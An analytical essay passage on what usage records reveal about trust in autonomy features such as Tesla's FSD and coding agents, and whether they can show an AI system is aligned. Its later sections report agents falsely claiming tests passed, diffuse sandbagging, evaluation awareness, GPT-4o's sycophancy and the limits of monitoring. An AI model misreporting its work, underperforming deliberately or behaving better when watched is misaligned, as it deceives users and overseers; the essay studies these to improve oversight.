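Overall use rose sharply around the release, but the shift away from highways had started earlier and was no faster in the quarter after the release than in the two quarters before. That looks more like drivers gradually getting used to the system, or a different kind of customer joining, than a response to one release. The rise in overall use is also ambiguous, because the tables include FSD miles only from cars with Tesla's newer computer, and the number of those cars was growing. Tesla could resolve much of this by comparing how the same drivers used FSD in the same cars before and after the release.

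### Encouraging use at random

A maker can find out whether non-users are missing out by randomly choosing some customers and making the feature easier for them to use. Statisticians call this a randomised encouragement design. Chance decides who gets the encouragement, but each customer still decides whether to use the feature. It works like this:

1. The maker takes 20,000 customers who have the feature and randomly gives half of them a new default, with the feature switched on. The other half keep the old default, with the feature off.
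2. Everyone remains free to change the setting.
3. Over the same period, the maker records how many people in each half use the feature and how many have a good outcome, such as a month without a collision or a task that passes review. People who leave the feature off count too.
4. The maker compares the two halves as wholes, and then divides the difference in outcomes by the difference in use.

Suppose the results are as follows:

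| | Old default | New default | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who use the feature | 20% | 60% | 40 points |
| People with a good outcome | 70% | 74% | 4 points |

Out of every 100 people, the new default got 40 to use the feature and produced 4 more good outcomes. If the default helped only by getting those 40 to use the feature, using it raised their chance of a good outcome by 4/40, or 10 percentage points.

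That "if" assumes, among other things, that the default affects outcomes only through use. If the maker also sent the second group a safety tutorial, and the tutorial alone raised good outcomes by 1 point, the feature's effect would be 3/40, or 7.5 points. It also assumes that the default doesn't drive anyone away. If some owners would have used the feature by choice but turn it off because they're annoyed that the maker switched it on, they would distort the result.

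One person's use also must not affect other people's outcomes. This condition could easily fail in a software team, where a programmer who lets an agent write more code gives colleagues more to review. The maker could avoid most of that problem by assigning whole teams to one default or the other.

The experiment also has to be large. With 10,000 people in each half, the 95% confidence interval for the 10-point effect runs from about 7 to 13 points, but with 1,000 in each half it runs from almost zero to 20. Dividing by the difference in use magnifies any error in the outcomes, so the sample must be far larger if the encouragement persuades only a few people.

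The 10 points apply only to the people whose behaviour the default changed. The experiment doesn't measure the effect on the 20% who would have used the feature anyway, or on the 40% who left it off even under the new default and may have the best reasons for refusing it.

A negative result would support the non-users. If good outcomes had fallen from 70% to 66%, the effect would be −10 points, and the people who followed the default would, on average, have been better off before. The maker should restore the old default instead of trying to persuade people to use the feature. The result wouldn't prove that those people had judged the system carefully, since some may never have heard of it, or that all of them were worse off. A measure such as collisions also leaves out any effort the feature saved them.

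A positive result shows that people were leaving a useful feature off, but not why. To find out why, the maker could try different encouragements on different groups. One group might get accurate figures on how well the system handles each type of road, and another might get the same system with fewer alerts. If the figures raise both use and good outcomes, mistaken distrust was probably part of the problem, and if having fewer alerts raises both, the design probably was.

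### What the maker has to record

A count of activations means little without a count of the occasions when the person could have used the feature. An owner who switched a system on 30 times last month might have had 40 chances or 300. The records therefore need to include trips or tasks where the person could have used the feature but didn't, and any conditions that might explain the choice, such as the weather or the kind of task.

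Makers also need to know why drivers take over. The records may look similar whether a driver brakes because the car hasn't noticed a cyclist or takes the wheel to park at home. Asking a random sample of drivers to choose a reason soon after a takeover would help. But once a driver has braked for the cyclist, the maker can only estimate, perhaps by simulation, whether the car would have stopped in time.

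For the same reason, the maker has to collect outcomes both when the feature is on and when it is off. Comparing the two sets directly can still give the wrong answer, because people choose when to use the feature. Suppose programmers give a coding agent most of their hard tasks and keep most of the easy ones, so that 80 of the agent's 100 tasks are hard, compared with 20 of the programmers' 100.

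| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All the tasks it or they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's success rate | 95% | 60% | 67% |
| Programmers' success rate | 90% | 50% | 82% |

The agent is better at both kinds of task but looks 15 points worse overall. With FSD, the bias probably favours the system, since highways made up 63% of its North American miles in 2025 but 46% of manual ones. Separating the results by road type can't remove differences that no sensor records, such as a driver's habit of taking over when a street feels unfamiliar. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly encouraging some people to use the system, then comparing everyone in each group, whatever they chose.

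Finally, the maker needs a measure of reliability that doesn't depend on when customers choose to use the system. Tesla's fixed-route tests provide one. They took FSD through more than 230,000 traffic situations in six European cities, and it passed 98.9% of 6,974 roundabouts and 99.2% of intersections. Tesla chose the routes, so cautious drivers can't have raised the pass rates by using FSD only in easy situations. But Tesla also graded the tests itself, they took place in different countries from most FSD driving, and they don't measure how often a person would have passed. The maker of a coding agent could have it attempt copies of a random sample of the jobs that users did by hand, in a setting where it can do no damage.

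### Measuring the gap between trust and trustworthiness

Some researchers want to detect miscalibrated trust while a person is working, so that the system can respond immediately. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that does this and tested it with 15 people on hiring, financial and legal tasks. The software keeps two scores between 0 and 1, one for the person's trust and one for the system's trustworthiness. It records overtrust when the trust score is higher by more than a set margin (0.06 to 0.08, depending on the task), and undertrust when it is lower by more than that margin.

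The trust score starts from a questionnaire and changes after each chatbot answer, depending on whether the person accepted the answer and how they rated it. The trustworthiness score starts at 0.925, the underlying language model's score on MMLU, a general test of knowledge. A hidden researcher lowers it after planting a flaw in an answer and raises it after a correction.

All 15 sessions began in undertrust, before anyone had used the chatbot. The participants' average intention to trust was about 5 on a scale of 1 to 7, a trust score of 0.658, so they weren't especially suspicious. But to count as calibrated on a legal task, someone needed a score of at least 0.865, or an average answer of about 6.2. A maker using the same method could conclude that nearly all its customers undertrusted its product only because it had set a high starting threshold for calibrated trust.

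Timing caused another false reading. In one legal session, a planted flaw cut the trustworthiness score to 0.492 before the participant had seen the flawed answer. This produced the session's largest overtrust gap, 0.384. At the next step, the trust score fell and the gap shrank to 0.158.

Participants' trust scores didn't change after 16 of 25 such drops in trustworthiness. The participants may have missed the flaws, or the score may be too crude to register their doubts. We can't tell which from this study, because the researcher who planted the flaws also decided how much each one mattered, so there was no independent measure of reliability. The researcher also chose when to correct or explain an answer, and 8 of 21 such interventions came soon after trust had dropped, so we can't tell what the interventions achieved.

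Ding and colleagues treat these problems as findings about the tool rather than its users. They conclude that a gap between two scores isn't enough to tell which one is wrong. For the next version, they propose either starting from evidence about the task at hand or leaving the person's state undefined until there is enough such evidence.

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object more broadly that researchers treat calibrated trust and appropriate reliance as different things but largely measure both by counting how often people follow the AI. CRiDiT has the same weakness because the decision to accept or reject an answer makes up about 85% of each update to its trust score. A method like this would classify someone as distrustful if they trusted a driving system but drove manually because they enjoyed it.

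Their other objection is that calibration requires a known right answer. In their example, an app correctly tells a hiker which of two paths is shorter. The hiker takes that path, which has no shelter, and slips and is hurt as a storm gets worse. The app's accuracy about the distance doesn't settle whether following it was a good decision. Usage records have the same limitation when an agent's code passes every test but does something nobody needed.

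Benk and Sokol also point out that people often handle uncertainty by setting a rule in advance instead of weighing each case. A programmer might decide never to let an agent work on a live system. Usage records would then show no use there before or after an upgrade, just as they would if the programmer mistakenly distrusted the agent. Such rules may be common. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of developers who work with AI used it to generate code in areas they knew, but only 20% used it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems.

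### Can makers simply ask people?

Questionnaires can measure beliefs that usage logs can't, but people's answers are only loosely related to what they do. An experiment in *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) found that trust in a chatbot's competence was the only kind of trust that predicted whether people relied on its advice. People one standard deviation above average in that trust relied on the chatbot about a fifth of a standard deviation more than average. Their opinions before the conversation were more than twice as strong a predictor.

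People can even rely heavily on AI they have little trust in. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) described AI as weak at maths and prone to making things up, but relied on it heavily because it was available when people weren't. One said that AI was the only option for someone stuck at 2 a.m. A tired driver might likewise use a system they don't much trust because the alternative is worse.

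People may also struggle to say what they trust. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 people in the UK 15 predictions by an AI that classified skin lesions. For each one, participants rated their trust in the prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate they thought it was. They had difficulty telling the three apart, and their ratings didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases, though months of using a product might have a different effect.

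Surveys of software developers show that use of AI can rise while stated trust in it falls. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, runs a large survey every year. Its *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. The company's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, says in McKinsey's *Building trust to scale AI* that trust in AI's output meanwhile fell from about 40% to about 30% in a year. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), 33% of respondents trusted the accuracy of AI tools and 46% distrusted it.

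A year later, trust seemed to have soared. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reports that more than 87% of respondents had some level of trust in AI's output. But the survey had changed the possible answers. In 2025, people chose between degrees of trust and distrust. In 2026, they chose between these:

| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
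| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI | 0.5% |

The 87% includes everyone who chose one of the four answers that begin with "trust". Someone who "somewhat distrusted" AI in 2025 could have chosen the first or third answer a year later without changing their mind. On a similar question in both years, the share of people who viewed using AI in their work favourably rose only from 60% to 62%. Most of the apparent jump in trust therefore probably comes from the wording.

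The newer answers are more useful than the old ones because they show the conditions people attach to their trust. They also help explain how use can grow without much trust, since someone who can easily check an agent's work doesn't need to trust it much.

Google's DORA programme, which studies how companies develop software, offers uncertain evidence of the same split. Google Cloud (2025) reports that 90% of respondents used AI at work and 30% had little or no trust in the code it generated. According to TechTarget (2025), use had risen from 76% a year earlier, while the share with at least some trust had fallen from 87.9% to 70%. But TechTarget also reports that 39.2% had little or no trust in 2024, which can't be on the same basis as the 87.9% because the two add up to 127%.

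The 87.9% probably includes people who trusted AI "a little". If so, the share who trusted it at least "somewhat" rose from about 61% in 2024 to 70% in 2025. Use and trust would then have risen together in Google's survey, while they moved in opposite directions in Stack Overflow's.

None of these surveys followed the same people from year to year. Our World in Data notes that Stack Overflow's respondents are not a random sample, and that the question about use stayed the same from 2023 to 2025, apart from a more detailed "yes" answer in 2025, then changed in 2026. The surveys also ask about use at work, which employers may have required, so some of the growth may not be voluntary.

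*How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) found that developers who used AI more tended to trust it more, though the trend was not particularly strong. Heavy users were as likely as light users to worry about relying on it too much. Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show whether trust led to more use or use led to more trust.

Developers' accounts of their own behaviour also need checking. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) summarises a workplace study in which developers came to find AI tools more useful and enjoyable, but no more trustworthy. They also reported being more productive, but records of their work showed no statistically significant change. *Evolving with AI* (2026) therefore compares surveys with developers' activity logs. In its survey, 61% said their reliance on AI had grown since they started using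 it, and 15% said it had fallen.

A short survey about a particular choice would separate the explanations better. When a driver finishes a trip with the system off, the maker could occasionally ask, through the car, whether they expected it to do badly, found it a nuisance or didn't think of it. The maker could then compare each driver's answer with what they did after the next update.

### What privacy rules out

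Detailed records of where people drive or what they ask an AI to do are sensitive. One way to protect users is to have software classify the records and release only totals, as Anthropic did in its study of agents, using Claude to sort the tasks.

Some of the most useful tests need only totals. The encouragement experiment needs just four percentages, two from each group, so no analyst has to look at anyone's trips. Totals by road type or kind of task can also show whether use rises where a system has improved.

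But a fleet of drivers like Hana and a fleet of drivers like Viktor can produce the same total. A carmaker could avoid this problem by having each car calculate its driver's resolution and upload only that number, or by publishing only how many drivers fall into each range.

Classification errors make people's choices look less skilful than they are. Suppose software labels each of Hana's drives as good or bad for the system, and mislabels 10% of each kind. It will label 34 drives as good, and she had the system on for 27 of them, or 79%. It will label 66 as bad, and she had it on for 3, or 5%. Her resolution will appear to be 75 points instead of 100, although she made no mistakes. The distortion is worse if the software uses the person's behaviour to choose the label, for example by labelling a task difficult because the user interrupted it. The records would then show that people interrupt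 difficult tasks, whether or not they do.

Even complete logs can't answer some questions. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, notes that such records contain what users say next but mostly leave out what they privately believe and later decide. A log may show a user thanking a chatbot for its advice or arguing with it, but it usually won't show whether the user followed the advice.

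The records may also leave out the most worried users. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 81% of respondents had concerns about the security and privacy of data when using AI agents. If the most worried users refuse to share their data, the remaining records will make customers look more trusting than they are. Removing personal details from the records can also hide differences between groups. The patients in Nefs's account who never started closed-loop mode were disproportionately Black and Hispanic, and a pump maker whose records left out ethnicity could not notice this.

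## Can usage records show whether an AI system is aligned?

Usage records come from people who checked the system at least some of the time, and who stopped it or undid its work when they disliked what they saw. The records are therefore good evidence about failures users can recognise, but much weaker evidence about how the system behaves when nobody is checking, which is also part of alignment.

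### What users catch that tests miss

A developer who lets an agent edit their code has to deal with any mistakes, so the work they are willing to delegate reflects a judgement that has consequences for them. They also know what they meant by a request. If they ask an agent to fix a failing test and it deletes the test, they would restore it, whereas a benchmark that only checks whether any tests fail would record a success.

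Real use also produces far more data than a test suite can. Users might reverse the results of 2% of tasks before an update and 2.6% after it. A maker comparing 100,000 tasks from each period would see about 600 extra reversals, far more than chance could explain. In a 500-task test, the same change would mean about 13 failures instead of 10, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Different user reactions expose different problems. When users reject a plan, they can reveal a misunderstanding before it does any damage. When they interrupt an agent, they respond to a problem while it is working. A developer may reverse the agent's work days later, after finding a fault that nobody saw at the time. If many people stop letting an agent work on databases after an incident but keep using it for everything else, its maker knows where to look for the problem, even if it never thought to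 test for it.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) describes an analysis of usage records by Tang and others, which covered 20,574 real coding sessions and identified seven recurring ways in which agents and developers were at odds. Most made extra work for developers and reduced their trust rather than causing damage. In most of the visible resolutions, the developer had to correct the agent explicitly, and usage records contain this sort of evidence.

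Real tasks are also useful because they don't look like tests. A model that recognises an evaluation may behave better during it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. METR (2026) raised the same concern in March, in a review of Anthropic's earlier sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6.

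However, a reversal doesn't show why the agent failed. An agent can produce the same bad file because it misunderstood the request, lacked the skill or was pursuing some other goal. Only the last is clearly misalignment, and the agent's maker would have to examine the session or try to reproduce the behaviour to tell which it was.

### When the agent asks first

An agent's requests for clarification are a second source of evidence, because they come before the user has seen a problem. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, and treats these stops as a form of oversight. In 11% of the stops in its sample, Claude stopped to get approval or confirmation before acting. These stops are the most relevant to alignment.

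Counting the questions isn't enough, since an agent can ask often and still ask at the wrong times. Here are two agents that each receive 20 ambiguous tasks and 80 clear ones, and each ask 25 questions:

| | Asks on ambiguous tasks | Asks on clear tasks |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 17 of 20 (85%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Second agent | 5 of 20 (25%) | 20 of 80 (25%) |

The first agent recognises ambiguity fairly well and the second doesn't recognise it at all. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as Plan Mode may affect how often it stops. To find out how well an agent recognises ambiguity, someone would have to judge which tasks were ambiguous without knowing whether the agent had asked.

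Even well-timed questions from an agent are mainly evidence of competence and caution. An agent could ask sensible questions about file names and still conceal an action its user would have forbidden.

### Failures too rare for one user to meet

Serious failures may be so rare that most users never see one. If each task independently has a probability *p* of serious failure, a user who gives the agent *n* tasks has a 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of encountering at least one. If *p* is 1 in 10,000 and *n* is 200, that chance is about 2%, so about 98% of users could truthfully report that the agent had never seriously failed.

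| Serious failures | Chance of meeting one in 200 tasks | Expected failures among 100,000 such users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 tasks | 87% | 200,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 18% | 20,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 2,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.02% | 20 |

Drivers face the same difficulty. At the rate Tesla reports for FSD on local streets, someone who drove 12,000 miles a year there would have a major collision about once in 140 years, so a driver's own experience can't show whether the true rate is half or double the reported one.

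A maker that pools all its users' records can rule out much rarer failures than any one user can. If *n* tasks pass without a failure, the maker can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 tasks without a failure, or only 150 users with 200 tasks each. But this calculation assumes that someone would notice every failure. If users notice only one in ten, the maker needs about 300,000 tasks, and if they can't notice any, no number of tasks is enough.

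Makers can partly get around the rarity of crashes by counting near misses. Tesla's European dossier reports 74% to 84% fewer activations of automatic emergency braking with FSD than in manually driven Teslas with the same safety features. Because these activations are more common than crashes, Tesla can measure their rate more precisely. They are useful only if they rise and fall with the crashes people care about, and drivers' choice of when to use FSD affects both counts.

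The assumption that every task carries the same risk is a bigger problem for alignment. An agent might behave well in ordinary work and badly only when it has an administrator's password and no sign that it is being monitored. A million harmless web page edits would then add almost no evidence that the agent is aligned, because none of them tested it in that situation.

### Failures that leave no trace

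Users can miss some failures even when they are common. In its risk report, Anthropic considers the threat of "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does slightly worse work than it could across many tasks. Users would think the agent had ordinary ability and keep using it.

Bayes' rule shows why continued use can't rule out hidden misalignment. In the example below, a researcher starts out 80% confident that an agent is aligned, and assigns 10% each to open misalignment, which users can see, and hidden misalignment, which they can't. The researcher then learns that a user was still giving the agent difficult work after six months.

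| The agent is | Probability before | Chance the user would continue | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 80% | 90% | 86% |
| Openly misaligned | 10% | 30% | 4% |
| Misaligned but hiding it | 10% | 90% | 11% |

The researcher has good reason to worry less about open misalignment. But an aligned agent is still eight times as likely as a hidden misaligned one, just as it was at the start. Thousands more satisfied users would not change that ratio, because a user would be equally likely to continue in either case. Evidence against hidden misalignment has to come from observations that would differ between an aligned agent and one hiding its misalignment.

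### Agents write the reports that people judge them by

Users of coding agents often judge the work by reading the agent's summary of it, so their later behaviour is partly a response to that summary. If an agent writes "all tests pass" without running any, its user may be just as satisfied as if it had run them.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared such summaries with independent logs in 5,851 sessions from real developers, most of them using Claude Code. The software around the agent records each action, so the agent can't reword the log afterwards. On average, the summaries mentioned only 9.4% of the agents' actions. When another language model tried to reconstruct the actions from a summary alone, it scored about 0.2 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

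The 9.4% is less alarming than it sounds, because the method matched each claim to at most one action. The median report made four claims, while the median session contained 59 actions. A report with four claims about 59 actions could be matched to at most 7% of them, however honest it was. A useful summary also wouldn't list every file the agent had opened.

A thin or misleading report is a very weak sign that something has gone wrong. In sessions where developers later changed or removed the agent's code, the share of actions missing from the reports was only about 1.6 percentage points higher than in other sessions. Some reports also made claims that no action in the log supported. One agent reported that all tests passed when it had only searched the text of the test files, and another reported creating a request to merge code when the log contained no such step.

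It is unclear how common false claims are. The researchers checked 99 claims by hand and found support in the log for 36 of them. All 99 were claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle, so the proportion doesn't apply to all claims. A language model judged the same claims and found support for about two-thirds, but it agreed so poorly with the hand checks that the researchers drew no conclusions from its judgments.

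They also tested whether reports drift towards what an agent had planned to do. Their index is the share of a report's steps that appear in the same order in the plan, minus the share that appear in the same order in the log. For example, an agent might plan to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but then edit twice and never test. If it reports reading, editing and testing, all three steps match the plan and two match the log, so the index is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33.

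The index averaged only slightly above zero, but it rose steeply as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55. Part of that rise is built into the measure, because the index can be positive only when an agent departed from its plan. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so the report can't resemble the plan more than the log does. The finding is therefore a reason to check reports against logs, but weak evidence that agents cover up changes of plan.

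Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that software should flag any outcome an agent claims, such as passing tests, when the log contains no action that could have verified it. Flags would also make usage records more informative, because a developer who keeps an agent's work after seeing one has made a better-informed choice.

### What happens when use becomes the target

Usage is most informative when nobody is trying to raise it. Once a company trains a model on users' reactions, or pays people for using it, usage can rise without the system getting better. This is an example of Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

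In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then widely used in ChatGPT, with training based partly on users' approval. The updated model was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models by scoring their responses with several reward signals and making high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A simplified example shows how a change in weights can reverse what a model learns:

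| | Quality score | User rating | Total at 90% quality, 10% rating | Total at 50% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reply | 8 | 5 | 7.7 | 6.5 |
| Flattering reply | 6 | 9 | 6.3 | 7.5 |

Before the launch, the small group of users who tried OpenAI's new model in a test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to launch because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

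User data can still be useful, despite this episode. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, saw from early use and other signals over the weekend that the model was misbehaving, and began a full rollback on Monday. The same kind of data had misled the company before launch. It may have been more helpful afterwards because a much larger public was using the model for things the test had not measured.

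Tesla's insurance discount encourages customers to use Full Self-Driving (FSD) more but doesn't change the model. One version offers up to 10% off certain coverages, and InsideEVs' *Tesla Needs You To Use Full Self-Driving So Badly* reports that customers must drive at least half their miles with FSD on to get the full discount. A driver at 45% near the end of the month therefore has a reason to switch it on for trips they would rather drive themselves.

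The other version changes the driver's Safety Score, which Tesla uses to set the premium. FSD miles count as a perfect 100, and manual miles count at the driver's ordinary score:

*score with FSD* = *f* × 100 + (1 − *f*) × *ordinary score*

Here *f* is the share of miles with FSD on. A driver with an ordinary score of 70 who uses FSD for 60% of their miles gets a score of 60 + 28 = 88. Tesla North's *Tesla Insurance Update* (2026) lists Texas, Arizona and Illinois among the states with this scoring, and California and Florida among those without it.

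The formula rewards FSD use most for the drivers with the lowest scores. Each extra percentage point of FSD use adds 0.3 points to a score of 70 but only 0.05 to a score of 95. That may be sensible if FSD drives better than they do. But it also encourages people whose manual driving Tesla rates as poor to use FSD more, and the formula scores their FSD miles at 100 whether or not they supervise the car carefully.

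The discount is better evidence than the miles it produces, because an insurer loses money if it misjudges the risk. Tesla also sells FSD, though, so it could accept a loss on insurance to sell more FSD. Stumpf's *Tesla FSD Super Users Can Now Get Half-Price Car Insurance* describes a 50% discount for FSD users from another insurer, Lemonade. Lemonade doesn't sell FSD, so its discount suggests that it expects fewer or cheaper claims, though it may also be paying to attract customers.

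One goal of Elon Musk's 2025 pay award is 10 million active FSD subscriptions, nearly six times the 1.74 million Tesla had in the third quarter of 2026. Tesla could move closer to that goal through price cuts, bundles and automatic renewals without changing what anybody thinks of the software. The award doesn't prove that Tesla sets its prices to reach the goal, but it means subscription growth is no longer a neutral measure of demand.

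Employers have created similar incentives. News reports in 2026 described employees giving AI tools pointless work because their companies tracked, ranked or set targets for AI use. If a programmer needs an agent for 10 tasks a week and invents 15 more to reach a target of 25, the records will show two and a half times as much use as the work required. They may also show a low rate of interruptions, because nobody cares how the invented tasks turn out. An analyst could easily mistake this combination for a sign that the team had learned to trust its agent.

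### Is a well-calibrated user enough?

Even without these incentives, usage wouldn't be a complete measure of alignment, according to Benk and Sokol. They argue that researchers have applied the idea of calibrated trust to problems it doesn't suit. They draw on decision theory's distinction between small and large worlds. In a small world, a person can list the possible outcomes and, at least in principle, learn how likely each one is. In a large world, they can't list all the outcomes and may not be sure what they want.

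Calibration needs a stable standard for judging the AI, and Benk and Sokol think large worlds often lack one. People form many of their preferences while making a decision, and an AI that takes part can change them. GPT-4o's sycophancy illustrates this, though the example is not theirs. If a chatbot talks someone into a reckless business plan, it may then serve that new goal very well, and the person may rate it highly for that.

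They also divide decisions into levels, which helps explain what usage records leave out. A programmer can decide whether to accept an agent's change, how to check such changes, and whether the feature is worth building. The first decision appears in the records as a click. The second appears only partly, for example as a choice of permission settings. The third usually doesn't appear at all, so the records could miss a case where an agent does excellent work on a project it should have advised the programmer to abandon.

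The argument is persuasive about alignment, which depends on what people intend as well as on whether an answer is correct. It is a weaker objection to using calibration for narrower jobs. An insulin pump has a target range for glucose, and a driving system can be judged on whether it avoids collisions. These measures don't capture everything a user wants, but a person can still trust the system too much or too little on each of them.

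Even in a large world, someone has to decide whether to hand over a task, and they can decide better if they know how reliable the system is on the parts that can be checked. Benk and Sokol accept that trust matters, but they object to treating its calibration as a general-purpose measure. They propose judging instead whether a person and an AI structured the decision well, which they admit is hard to do when the outcome is bad. They don't test a way of measuring this, so for now their paper explains the limits of usage data better than it shows what should replace that data.

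### What an alignment claim needs besides use

A company that claims its models are safe has to address behaviour that users can't see. Anthropic tries to do this in its August 2026 risk report by making separate claims about misalignment. It argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the misalignment it knows about would probably do little harm, and that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely. It also argues that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in many of the cases where those claims are wrong.

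The evidence for these claims comes mostly from outside ordinary use. On unknown misalignment, for example, Anthropic draws on an alignment assessment and on its experience with earlier models, with deliberately adversarial training processes, and with training the models in question. The safeguards include monitoring, code reviews and sandboxes, which are environments that limit what a model can reach. Usage records can help with the claim about known misalignment, because complaints and reversals show how often it causes trouble. Monitors can also search these records.

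Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of METR, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the quality of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

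People hand over more work as models become more capable, but greater capability also removes the main reason METR gave for thinking the risk low. Use could therefore rise while the case for safety weakens, so growing use is not good evidence of safety by itself.

The review also shows why outsiders need more than a company's public summary. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Their own access was limited to the internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but they say that it redacted nothing and that its comments did not change their conclusions.

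Other developers also combine several kinds of evidence. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and deployment, simulated deployment, and adversarial audits, in which testers search for misbehaviour. Each can catch something that ordinary use would miss. For example, an auditor can create a rare situation in which a model might misbehave, instead of waiting for a customer to run into it.

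Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no accepted way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model better behaved or just better at the benchmark. A model that had learned to please its testers would probably please its users too, so good usage figures wouldn't resolve that doubt.

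### What regulators already require

Existing rules require companies to report some of the evidence, mostly about harm and seldom about voluntary use. California has long required companies that test autonomous vehicles on its roads to report disengagements, which are occasions when the technology failed or the test driver had to take over for safety. The companies also report their autonomous miles, which makes it possible to calculate disengagements per mile.

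That rate is easy to misread. A company that tests on quiet roads will have fewer disengagements than one that tests in central San Francisco, even if its technology is worse. A company could also improve its figures by telling test drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make the testing more dangerous. The drivers are usually employees doing their job, so the reports don't show what people would choose to delegate. The state's revision of the rules, formally proposed in April 2025, replaces the disengagement counts with reports of events such as system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, which depend less on a driver's judgement about when to step in.

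The federal crash reports cover Level 2 systems such as FSD, which fall outside California's rules for autonomous vehicles, but the reports lack the mileage figures that California collects.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime, a duty known as post-market monitoring. Providers must also report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing most of the high-risk rules, in some cases until August 2028.

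| | California disengagement reports | US federal crash reports | EU post-market monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| What companies report | Failures and safety-related takeovers in testing | Serious crashes with the system recently on | Serious incidents |
| Amount of use | Autonomous miles | Not required | Depends on the provider's monitoring plan |
| Open to the public | Yes | Yes, with redactions | No general duty to publish |
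| Occasions when people left the system off | No | No | Not specifically |

The Act would also not cover much of what this evidence concerns. Cars mostly fall under separate vehicle approval rules. A coding agent isn't high-risk just because it acts without human approval, although developers of the most capable general-purpose models must separately report serious incidents. Insulin pumps are the most likely of the three products to come under the monitoring rules, if their dosing algorithms count as AI.

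### What a public report on autonomy use should contain

A useful report would combine the strengths of these schemes and add the information about choice that all of them lack. For each autonomy feature, a maker could publish the following every quarter, with the same definitions each time:

| What to publish | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| How many people have access, have paid, have ever used the feature, and used it this quarter | Separates buying from using |
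| The spread of use among them, out of all the occasions when they could have used it | Shows whether an average hides many people who never use it |
| How much use came with a discount, an employer's target or a new default | Separates voluntary use from the rest |
| Takeovers, rejections and reversals, with reasons from a random sample of users | Separates failures from preferences |
| Outcomes with the feature on and off, in comparable conditions | Shows whether people were right to use it or leave it off |
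| Changes in use after each major incident and update | Shows whether people respond to the system's performance |
| A sample of the agent's own reports, checked against its logs | Shows whether users had accurate information |
| Serious failures found by monitors or auditors that no user had reported | Gives a rough idea of what users miss |

The last row would be especially helpful in judging the others. If auditors examined a random sample of sessions and found 50 serious failures, of which users had noticed 40, the maker could treat a fall in complaints as some evidence that failures had become less common. If users had noticed only two, a fall in complaints would be very weak evidence. The auditors may miss failures as well, so even the first result would give only an upper estimate of the share of failures that users notice.

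A maker could publish nearly all of this as totals, but it would also need to let an outside group check the underlying records and publish its findings without the maker's permission. Otherwise, a company with a subscription target would choose the definitions, do the counting and decide which results the public sees.
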